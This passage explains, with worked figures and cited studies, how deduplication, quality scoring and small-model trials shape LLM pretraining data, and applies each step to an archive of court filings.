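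A single suffix array for a very large collection is expensive, so developers often divide the text into parts and search each separately. Copies in different parts never meet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, worked out the consequence for software that deletes every copy of a passage it finds more than once in the same part. If a passage has C copies spread at random over N parts, the expected share that survives is

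(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

Suppose a dataset is split at random into 50 parts, and every copy of a passage is deleted from any part that contains more than one. On average, 98% of the copies survive if the passage appears twice in the dataset, and 14% survive if it appears a hundred times. A passage that appears a thousand times will almost certainly vanish. If this happened to the certificate of service in legal filings, a model would have no examples of one to learn from.

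A Bloom filter detects overlap with fewer computing resources. It is a long row of bits, all starting at 0. The software hashes each n-gram to several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. If every position for a new n-gram is already 1, that n-gram has almost certainly occurred before. The row stays the same size however much text passes through. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, gives this as a reason for using a Bloom filter ahead of MinHash. Kandpal and colleagues used a Bloom filter to remove documents that shared more than 90% of their 20-grams. The filter doesn't record which document an n-gram came from, so this method could remove a brief that a lawyer assembled from passages in ten earlier briefs, even though it is not close to any one of them.

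All these methods compare wording. Developers can also compare embeddings to find documents with the same meaning but different wording, and remove those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) give a reason this may matter more for stronger models. They altered or translated each of 1,000 web documents and measured the direction in which training on each version would move a model's parameters. In weaker models, the directions for a document and its translation were often no more aligned than those for two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, they were consistently more aligned, so the translation taught the model less that was new.

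Kazdan and colleagues express this as an effective number of documents:

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures how similarly the model responds to two versions of one meaning, from 0 to 1. Suppose a million filings contain 10,000 distinct meanings. The effective number is about 91,000 for a model with ρ = 0.1 but only about 20,000 for one with ρ = 0.5. The formula assumes that two documents either share a meaning or have nothing in common, which is a crude description of filings. Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies in their training experiments because they could not train models large enough to recognise paraphrases.

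Removing documents because their embeddings are similar is risky for a legal archive. The embedding of a whole motion mostly reflects its subject, so two motions on the same question may have almost identical embeddings even if the facts favor opposite sides.

### How much damage repetition does

Lee and colleagues provided some of the best early evidence for deduplication. In C4, a widely used web dataset whose makers had already removed some duplicates, they found one 61-word sentence repeated 61,036 times. About 3% of the documents were near-duplicates, and 7% of the tokens were in repeated passages. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original and deduplicated versions and had them generate text without a prompt. About 1.9% of the original model's output belonged to 50-token passages copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash reduced this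 to 0.19%, and removing repeated passages reduced it to 0.14%. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting other text, and sometimes made them better. For filings that name debtors, tenants and defendants, less copying is a benefit in itself, although a model can still reproduce a private detail that appears only once in its training data.

Duplicates also distort testing. In C4, 4.6% of the held-out documents had a near-duplicate in the training data, as did 14.4% in a collection of news articles. A low loss on such documents may only reflect memorization. An archive's owner can reduce this problem by keeping all filings from one case, and all filings based on one template, on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.

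Hernandez and colleagues measured how repeated text affects general performance by training models on 100 billion tokens each. When 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% consisted of 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one half its size. With only 3% of tokens repeated, a model's ability to copy earlier passages fell to that of a model a third its size, while its overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. Models first trained on repeated data did worse, even after fine-tuning, than models trained from scratch on the new task. But because every model trained on the same number of tokens, the smallest had far more text per parameter than the largest, which makes it hard to compare sizes.

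Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with training budgets that grew with the model. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages that had already been through deduplication. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that the model saw once and 10% from a pool of documents that it saw R times. If T is the total number of tokens, the pool contains

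D = 0.1T / R

tokens. At R = 10 the pool is 1% of the total, and at R = 1,000 it is 0.01%. The amount of repeated text is the same in both cases.

Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, and that number fell as models grew. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a pool of about 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million. Varying the length of training from a quarter to four times the standard 20 tokens per parameter barely changed the most damaging number of repeats. At that number, loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a run without repeats.

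Those percentages sound small, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted them into wasted compute. They fitted a curve to the six runs without repeats at 20 tokens per parameter:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

For a run with repeats, they then found C*, the compute at which a clean run on this curve would have the same loss. The compute-equivalent loss is

1 − C*/C

For the largest model, C* was 67% of the compute used, so a third was wasted. For the smallest, 19% was wasted. The curve is shallow at this scale, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. On the curve, the largest model's clean run has a loss of about 2.93, while the worst run with repeats had a loss of about 3.01.

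If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, the run would have wasted roughly a tenth of its compute. A waste of a third is much more than that, which is good evidence that exact copies can harm a model, at least when they take up 10% of training.

Chudnovsky and colleagues' comparison with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, offers a possible explanation. Their learner sees only some of the inputs that determine the answer. The effect of the hidden inputs looks like random error, and the learner partly mistakes it for a pattern in the visible ones. When every row of data is new, these errors tend to cancel out. In r copies of one row the error is identical each time, so it adds up instead. The expected test error is

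σ² × [1 + tr(A⁻¹BA⁻¹)], with A = Cᵤ + rC_d and B = Cᵤ + r²C_d

where σ² is the variance due to the hidden inputs, the matrices Cᵤ and C_d summarise the visible inputs of the unique and the repeated rows, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The weight of the repeated rows in the fit grows with r, while the variance of their error grows with r². With few repeats, these rows have little influence. With very many repeats of a tiny set, the learner can fit those few rows without disturbing much else. The worst case lies between, where the repeated set is influential but too large to absorb cheaply. In simulations the peak also moved to larger repeated sets as the learner gained more visible inputs, much as it did in larger language models.

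The regression leaves out nearly everything particular to language models, so it shows that simple statistics can produce the pattern but doesn't prove that they cause it here. In the main experiment, each setting had one training run, the largest model was tiny by current standards, and the fitted curve was based on six points. A fitted formula puts the worst number of repeats at about 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96) for a model with N parameters. That gives about 7 repeats for a model with 8 billion parameters, but such a model is 23 times larger than any they tested, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the formula for exact predictions at very large sizes. All the repeats were exact copies of whole documents, so the experiment didn't test filings that share a template. Repeating an entire dataset a few times is a much milder case.

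### Why removing more copies did not always help

Penedo and colleagues got a clearly better model by deduplicating each of their 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately than by deduplicating across all of them, though they had expected the second method to give the best training data. To deduplicate across snapshots, they worked from the newest to the oldest and deleted every page that had a near-duplicate in a snapshot they had already processed. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens.

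To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. They trained one model on the surviving pages and another on the deleted pages, after removing duplicates within the deleted set. The model trained on the deleted pages was better. The surviving pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and appear in snapshot after snapshot, while much spam appears only once. If one lasting page appears in 50 snapshots and 50 spam pages appear once each, the lasting page makes up half of the 100 documents before deduplication, but only one of 51 afterwards. Removing the copies therefore also removed an accidental weighting towards better pages. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from breaking up groups of hundreds of thousands of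 copies, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. *DataComp-LM* (2024) offers some support, reporting that many duplicates remained in its final dataset with no apparent harm to the models trained on it.

Test runs also tend to understate the harm of repetition. A sample of 350 billion tokens is under 2% of a 20-trillion-token collection, so a page with 100 copies in the collection appears in the sample less than twice on average. A full training run would include many more of those copies.

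This caution also applies to the Tencent study, in which Wang and colleagues trained each model on 295 billion tokens. They compared ways of deduplicating FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, by the models' average score on eight tests.

| Treatment | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
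| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated chunk | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then a variable number of copies | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

Removing repeated passages helped more than removing whole documents, and keeping exactly one copy was not the best policy. The gap between the last two rows is too small to matter much. The variable rule kept more copies of short and moderately common chunks, and fewer of long or very common ones. The Tencent researchers inspected examples and found that the most frequent chunks were mainly menus, copyright notices and other templates, while chunks with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

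Some developers now separate finding copies from deciding how many to use. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, describes deduplicating each language across all snapshots but recording how many copies each document had, so that its makers could later repeat some documents on purpose. Copy counts would also be useful for filings, although a high count is harder to interpret there. A document may recur because it is an influential opinion that lawyers attach to hundreds of motions, or because it is a cover sheet that the court requires.

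### Two motions that share 95% of their text

Suppose a public defender's office files two motions, each to exclude drugs that police found in a car. Each motion has 2,000 words, and 1,900 of them are the same in both. In one case the officer held the driver for 7 minutes until a drug-sniffing dog arrived, and in the other for 50 minutes. The length of the delay may decide whether the search was lawful.

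Whether software treats the motions as duplicates depends on where the 100 different words are. They might form one passage of facts or be scattered so that every twentieth word differs.

| Test | Differences in one passage | Differences in every twentieth word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | No match | No match |
| MinHash, 14 bands of 8 | 99.96% chance of a match | 21% chance of a match |
| More than 90% of 20-grams shared | Match (94%) | No match (0%) |
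| Edit similarity above 0.8 | Match (0.95) | Match (0.95) |
| Shared passages of 50 tokens or more | Cuts 1,900 words from one motion | Cuts nothing |

Real motions fall between the two columns, with most of the differences in the statement of facts and a few names and dates elsewhere. So MinHash would probably match these motions and delete one. That saves 2,000 words but loses the contrast between 7 minutes and 50, which is the most instructive part of the pair, especially if the archive also has the judges' rulings.

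Stripping the shared text from one motion leaves a 100-word fragment with the facts of a traffic stop but not the argument that makes the delay important. Training a model on many such fragments would present facts and legal rules separately, giving it less chance to learn how lawyers connect them. Lee and colleagues raise the related concern that removing repeated passages may delete attributions and leave the content, because text that credits a source often recurs across documents. In a legal brief, this could remove the citation to a precedent.

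Keeping both motions adds only 1,900 words, so it is the best choice when there are just two. It becomes less attractive as more motions use the template, as the figures for 1,000 motions show.

| Treatment of 1,000 motions | Total words kept | Words of case-specific facts | Copies of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one | 2,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Keep one whole, strip the others | 101,900 | 100,000 | 1 |
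| Keep 30 whole, drop the others | 60,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Keep all | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Even 2 million words are negligible in a trillion-token training run, but an archive may have tens of thousands of such templates. For a large group, keeping about 30 complete motions with different facts and outcomes is a sensible compromise, though the number is only a guess because none of the training experiments described here used court filings. The rule in the Tencent study gives a similar pattern for single sentences. For a 300-character sentence, it would keep both copies if there were 2, 6 copies if there were 33, and 1 copy if there were 1,000.

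To recognise templates, the Tencent software replaces numbers with placeholders before it compares natural-language text. "The officer held the driver for 7 minutes" and "The officer held the driver for 50 minutes" would then count as the same sentence, and if it were common enough, the software could delete the number that decided a case. Before anyone applies this rule to filings, it should be changed to mask docket and page numbers but keep durations, amounts and ages, which would avoid most of the problem.

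## Scoring documents for quality

Developers score every document for quality and keep those that pass a threshold. The aim is to separate a clear brief from a page of scanning errors, which deduplication does not do. To produce the score, they may count simple features of the text, measure how predictable it is, train a classifier on examples they like, or have a language model grade it. Each method applies a standard that somebody chose, so the same filing can score well by one method and badly by another.

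### Rules that count features of the text

The scores that take the least compute count words, lines and repeats. Many developers still use the rules that DeepMind published with its Gopher model. Mohri and colleagues describe two rules of this kind. The first rejects a document if too many of its lines, paragraphs or n-grams are duplicates. The second requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with". Applied alone to a sample of Common Crawl, the first rule kept 45.3% of the tokens and the second kept 50.4%. Almost any English brief would pass the second rule, so in a legal archive it would mainly reject failed scans and pages of figures.

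Penedo and colleagues set their own thresholds by comparing more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same web snapshot. They looked for values more common in the worse version, turned these into 16 candidate rules, and trained small models to choose among the rules. The three they adopted remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end with punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

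These thresholds suit web pages, where a paragraph is usually a single line. Text extracted from a PDF often keeps the line breaks of the printed page. If the paragraphs of a brief are ten lines long, only about a tenth of its lines may end with punctuation, and the first rule would delete the brief because of its layout. Joining the lines of each paragraph before applying the rule avoids this problem.

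Reflection, the company that developed the Beam model, measured how much good text such rules can cost. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the usual thresholds would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science pages that the company had selected for training. Its developers therefore sorted pages by subject and designed separate rules for each. They compared rules by their efficiency:

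efficiency = (average quality of kept text − average quality of all text) / share of tokens removed

A language model graded the quality of a sample of pages from 0 to 4. A rule's efficiency is the rise in the average grade divided by the fraction of tokens the rule removes. A rule that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average grade from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5. Deleting pages at random has an efficiency of about zero.

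### Likelihood under a reference model

Another method is to train a small reference model on text that the developer considers good, and then measure its loss on every document. Developers usually report the result as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A low perplexity means that the reference model predicted the document well. *DataComp-LM* tests filtering by perplexity, using a reference model of 154 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. The researchers trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on the web pages with the lowest perplexity. It averaged 29.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 27.5 when they filtered with rules alone, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

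Predictable text has low perplexity, and boilerplate is very predictable to a model trained on similar text. The invented filing with 800 tokens of boilerplate and 200 of facts and argument had a total loss of about 607, which gives a perplexity of 1.8. Without the boilerplate, its perplexity is 20, so a filter that kept the documents with the lowest perplexity would favor the padded version. This effect would be weaker with a reference model trained on Wikipedia, which would predict court forms less well, and stronger with one trained on filings. The owner of a legal archive might therefore reject documents with very low perplexity as well as very high.

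### A classifier trained on chosen examples

*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM, got better results with fastText, an open-source program that classifies a text by the words and word pairs it contains. DCLM trained it on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for AI assistants. The others were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its top-rated answer. The negative examples were random web pages that had passed simple rules.

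The score is the probability that a page belongs with the positive examples. Keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. Together, all the filtering steps reduced the pool from 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

For models with 7 billion parameters, the classifier raised the average task score from 38.3 to 41.0. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 25.4% to 29.2%, where guessing gives 25%. With a higher learning rate, which means larger adjustments at each training step, the same classifier raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 38.3%. The gain therefore depends a lot on how the developer trains the model.

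The choice of positive examples mattered even more than the threshold.

| Positive examples | Average task score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit answers | 41.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages shared on Reddit | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Web pages shared on Reddit | 34.7 |

Three of the four classifiers gave worse results than using no classifier, including the one that selected pages resembling Wikipedia. The score measures how closely a page resembles the chosen examples, which helps only if those examples suit the tasks. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the successful examples were mostly instructions and question-and-answer text. A high DCLM score therefore roughly means that a page reads like an answer to a question.

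A classifier can also learn incidental features of its examples. The DCLM researchers deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from their Wikipedia examples because at least one of them appeared in 90% of articles. Someone training a classifier on good briefs should similarly delete the captions and signature blocks first. The negative examples should be ordinary filings, because a classifier trained to tell briefs from web pages may learn only to recognise legal text.

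### Grades from a language model

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3 70B, to grade 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Grading all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of those pages to predict the grades, and checked it on the rest. Running the smaller model on all of FineWeb still took 6,000 GPU hours.

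Keeping only pages with a rounded grade of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb. A model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored 37% on MMLU, against 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

The grading instructions base a page's score on whether it would be useful for teaching in primary or grade school. Penedo and colleagues chose this level to keep the model from favoring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. This choice also puts specialized legal arguments at a disadvantage.

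Presentation affects the grade too. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the facts, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. Between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, failed originally but passed after rewriting. A chatty review of a cup of tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to 3, a passing score. The language model may have changed more than style in some cases, so the percentages are approximate.

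The small classifier is only partly responsible. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people grade each of 100 pages using the same instructions, and the people's grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

### One motion under two scores

Bommarito and colleagues score documents in KL3M, the large legal collection, by how much they differ from high-quality legal text. They use high-quality legal sources to calculate control values for features such as line length, the proportion of capital letters, token entropy and repetition. A document's score is a weighted total of its differences from those values, so a lower score is better. Users can exclude documents that score above a chosen limit or set them aside for review.

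A second, simpler score looks only at stop words and formatting tokens:

distance = √Σ(fᵢ − cᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the frequency of token i in the document and cᵢ is its frequency in the control set.

Suppose KL3M's first score and the FineWeb-Edu classifier both rate the motion about the driver who waited 50 minutes for a drug-sniffing dog. The outcomes below are inferred from how the scores work, and no study has tested them.

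The motion would probably pass under KL3M's measure. It is written in full sentences and ordinary legal paragraphs, and many good legal documents also have captions in capitals. Its score would hardly change if the lawyer had misstated the law.

FineWeb-Edu's filter would probably reject the motion. Under the grading instructions, the motion might earn one point for basic information about police searches and perhaps another for touching on an educational topic. The third point requires key concepts from school curricula in a form suitable for teaching, which a request to a judge is unlikely to provide. The classifier also processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so unless someone splits the motion into parts, the grade depends on its caption and opening paragraphs. The discussion of the 50-minute wait may come too late to affect the grade.

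| Document | Distance from good legal text | Educational grade |
|---|---|---|
| The motion | Probably small: keep | Probably 1 or 2: reject |
| The same motion, badly scanned | Probably large: review or reject | Probably 0 or 1: reject |
| A certificate of service | Uncertain, because it is so short | Probably 0: reject |
| A school textbook page on police searches | Uncertain, because the layout differs | Probably 4 or 5: keep |

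Penedo and colleagues found that business, finance and law made up a smaller share of the collection after educational filtering, which fits the prediction for the motion. Bommarito and colleagues designed their score to catch damaged text in a legal collection, and it is better suited to that than to finding the most instructive filings.

### Better benchmark scores without lower loss

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as "The Data-Quality Illusion", found that when a classifier selects text that resembles its good examples, training a model on that text often doesn't make the model better at predicting those examples.

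They chose several high-quality sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers written by AI models, and KnowledgePile, which contains web text rich in knowledge. For each set, they trained a classifier to tell its documents from ordinary web pages, and kept only the top-scoring fraction of the web pages. They then trained models of 350 million parameters on 8 billion tokens of the selected text, with no repetition. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the high-quality set.

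As the filter became stricter, accuracy generally rose, while the loss on the high-quality set usually fell and then rose again. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the high-quality set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages did.

The explanation is that such a classifier ranks documents by a ratio:

r(x) = p_good(x) / p_web(x)

Here p_good is the probability of a document in the high-quality set, and p_web is its probability on the web. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 40% of the high-quality set and 20% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 5% of the set and 0.5% of the web. The ratio p_good/p_web is then 2 for the articles and 10 for the exam answers. A strict filter on this ratio keeps the exam answers and drops the articles, even though the articles are eight times as common in the high-quality set.

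To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring parts were also the most similar to ARC-Easy, which would explain why accuracy improved.

In another experiment, they selected the 20% of web text most like OpenOrca and used it as a new high-quality set, large enough to train on without repetition. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier to recognise the new set, and a model trained on the 1% of web text it ranked highest scored 53.8%. They conclude that filtered web text can be better for training than the high-quality set used to select it. But their high-quality set was itself filtered web text, so the comparison is closer to one between a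 strict filter and a looser one. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat a large library of carefully edited books.

A stricter proposed test of quality is whether a model trained on the better text predicts the worse text at least as well as a model trained on the worse text. This mostly held when the worse text was made by shuffling words. It failed for the classifier scores. Models trained on middle-scoring web text predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5% did.

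Nait Saada and colleagues agree that classifier filtering reliably improves benchmark results, and a developer could reasonably care more about those gains than about how well a model predicts OpenOrca. But the gains justify filtering only to the extent that the benchmarks resemble the model's intended use. School science questions are a poor guide to how well a model drafts motions, so the owner of a legal archive should also measure loss on held-out filings and accuracy on legal tasks. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using quality filters mainly to remove bad text at scale, and warn against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. Most of their models were very small, so it is somewhat uncertain how far their results apply to larger ones.

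Their classifiers also gave higher scores to short documents, because OpenOrca texts are shorter than most web pages. The bias disappeared only when they chose negative examples of similar length. Without that correction, a forty-page brief could score lower than a one-page motion because of its length.

### Separate scores and disagreement between scorers

A single grade can hide which property a document lacks. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, trained one model to give separate scores for factual accuracy, clear structure, engagement, general educational level, and suitability for primary and secondary pupils. A language model compared pairs of educational web pages on each criterion. The scoring model then learned to give every page a number s for each criterion, so that

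probability that page j beats page i = 1 / (1 + e^−(sⱼ − sᵢ))

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning the comparison. The best scoring model agreed with the language model on 91.7% of new comparisons. Small models trained on text selected with the separate scores averaged higher on nine benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The gains came mostly from particular tasks, and Garrod and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so chance could explain some of the difference.

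*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes separate labels for educational quality, topic, format and level of schooling. For filings, separate scores could cover the condition of the scan, the detail of the facts and the depth of the legal reasoning. A letter from someone without a lawyer might then get a passing score for its facts even if its legal reasoning was too weak to pass.

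Existing quality scores agree poorly on which documents are good. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and its own classifier against quality judgments by people and language models.

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating pages a language model would keep from the rest | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Separating hand-picked good and bad pages | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
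| Matching a language model's ranking of about 100 pages | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In the first two rows, the figure is the probability that the classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the last row, 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. Reflection's own classifier had an advantage in the first test because it was trained on the same language model's labels. The training results are better evidence for it. Models trained on its ranking of web pages were 1.35 times as compute-efficient as models trained on DCLM's.

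*DataComp-LM* found no such link between how well a filter matches human judgment and how good the resulting models are. The researchers had 16 graduate students and professors in AI judge 499 documents, with three people per document. The judges agreed only 71% of the time. The filter that best matched their majority opinion scored 0.82 on the measure in the first two rows above, yet it produced worse models than several fastText filters did. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models both scored about 0.73. The researchers suspect that people choose too narrow a range of documents.

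Even the advantage of DCLM over FineWeb-Edu depends on how the data is used. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens of each. The DCLM model scored 53.4% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model 42.9%. But when an already trained model looked up passages in either collection while answering, it scored 74.5% with DCLM and 75.2% with FineWeb-Edu. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also reports only modest differences between multilingual versions of the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers.

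Combining several scores may not help rank low-quality documents. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) notes that the DCLM score, the educational grade and similarity to Wikipedia barely distinguish one such document from another. If most filings score near the bottom on all three, their order may be mostly noise.

### Checking a filter before using it

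The most useful check is to read documents from both sides of the threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection's developers looked at what each promising rule would remove and keep, which sometimes led them to adjust the threshold or choose a rule with a lower efficiency score. The owner of a legal archive could read a hundred filings just above the threshold, a hundred just below it, and a hundred drawn at random from everything rejected. The random sample can reveal only common mistakes. If none of the 100 randomly chosen filings is worth keeping, about 3% of all rejected filings could still be good, or 270,000 in a pile of 9 million.

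The owner should also calculate the acceptance rate for each source. An overall rate of 10% might combine rates of 30% for appeal court opinions, 8% for briefs and 0.1% for letters from people without lawyers. If the owner wants all three, a separate threshold for each source is safer than one for the whole archive. Breaking the rates down by court, year, document length and whether the text came from a scan also helps. If acceptance drops sharply for the years before electronic filing, the score is probably measuring the quality of the scans. In that case, rescanning those filings with better software may recover more good text than moving the threshold.

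## Testing sources on small models and setting their shares

Quality scores and diversity measures only estimate what a text will teach a model. A developer can test this more directly by training several small models, each on a different source, and comparing how well they perform. The models have the same design, training settings and number of training tokens, so any large difference in the results should come from the text. The owner of a legal archive could test filings alongside other sources and use the results to decide what share of a larger training run should be filings.

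### Seven datasets compared

Kandpal and colleagues ran such a test to judge the Common Pile. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of seven datasets. KL3M is mostly securities filings, the Open License Corpus is mainly code, science and law, and Common Corpus is a multilingual collection of openly licensed text. The Comma dataset is the Common Pile after filtering, deduplication and a change in how often each source appears. The other three are the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb. OSCAR and FineWeb are both sets of web pages, with OSCAR lightly filtered and FineWeb filtered more carefully.

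Each model then answered seven sets of multiple-choice questions covering school science (ARC and OpenBookQA), exam subjects (MMLU), everyday knowledge (HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and PIQA) and social situations (SocialIQA). Random guessing would score 50% on PIQA, 33% on SocialIQA, 20% on CommonsenseQA and about 25% on the other four.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Mean of all seven scores | Published average |
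|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 29.0 | – |
| KL3M | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| The Pile | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| Comma | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| OSCAR | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 | 43.7 |

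The published averages are 1.3 to 2 points higher than the mean of the seven published scores. An eighth test on which every model scored between 50% and 53% would explain the difference. It could be WinoGrande, which has two possible answers per question, although Kandpal and colleagues say they left it out. The datasets rank in the same order by either average.

The KL3M model came last. Its 26.3% on MMLU is close to guessing, and over all seven tests it beat guessing by about 5 points, compared with 13 for the FineWeb model. HellaSwag and PIQA account for 58% of the gap between the two models. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity, and in PIQA it chooses how to do a practical task. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research in which HellaSwag scores depended most on subjects such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and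 sports. Annual reports contain very little text of these kinds.

The result is good evidence that corporate filings alone are a poor training set for a general-purpose model, but much weaker evidence about legal work. MMLU includes some law questions, but models of this size barely beat guessing on it, and none of the other six tests covers law. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Common Corpus has less English text than the Common Pile, and the two datasets were cleaned differently. The Comma dataset also contains examples of question answering and similar tasks. Without them, its published average fell from 40.8 to 40.0.

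Training a model on one source alone also doesn't show what that source would add to a mixture. A page of contract law may improve a model trained without contracts more than one trained only on contracts. To measure what filings add, the owner could train one small model on general text and another on the same text with a tenth of it replaced by filings.

### How well small trials predict large runs

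Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small models can show which datasets will work better for larger ones. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters. Random guessing would be right half the time. Comparisons at 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time and used about 2% as much compute as those at 1 billion. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 of these comparisons were wrong.

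Reliability varied by test. Very small models could rank datasets by their ARC Easy results, but HellaSwag needed far more compute and SocialIQA was hard to predict at any size. Prediction is difficult partly because small models often score near chance, which makes their accuracy mostly noise. *DataDecide* partly addresses this by recording the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model starts choosing that answer. Switching to this measure raised the share of correct choices between datasets from about chance to 80% on two coding tests, but did not help on two mathematics tests.

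For a legal archive, the same approach would mean giving a small model the facts of a motion and measuring the probability it assigns to the judge's actual ruling. Loss on general text is a less useful substitute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that this loss correlates poorly at small scale with later performance on tasks.

Training settings can also change the winner. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared the DCLM web dataset with a version of it that had gone through stricter deduplication. They trained a model of 125 million parameters on each. DCLM won at one learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. The researchers explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

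change in validation loss ≈ −η(v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, and g and v are the gradients of the loss on the training text and the validation text, respectively. The dot product v · g measures how much a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The last term, in which H describes the curvature of the validation loss, measures how much the step overshoots.

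The learning rate alone can change which of two datasets lowers the loss more. Suppose dataset A has v · g = 10 and a curvature value gᵀHg of 40, while dataset B has values of 9 and 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.098 and B by 0.0895. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.80 and B by 0.85.

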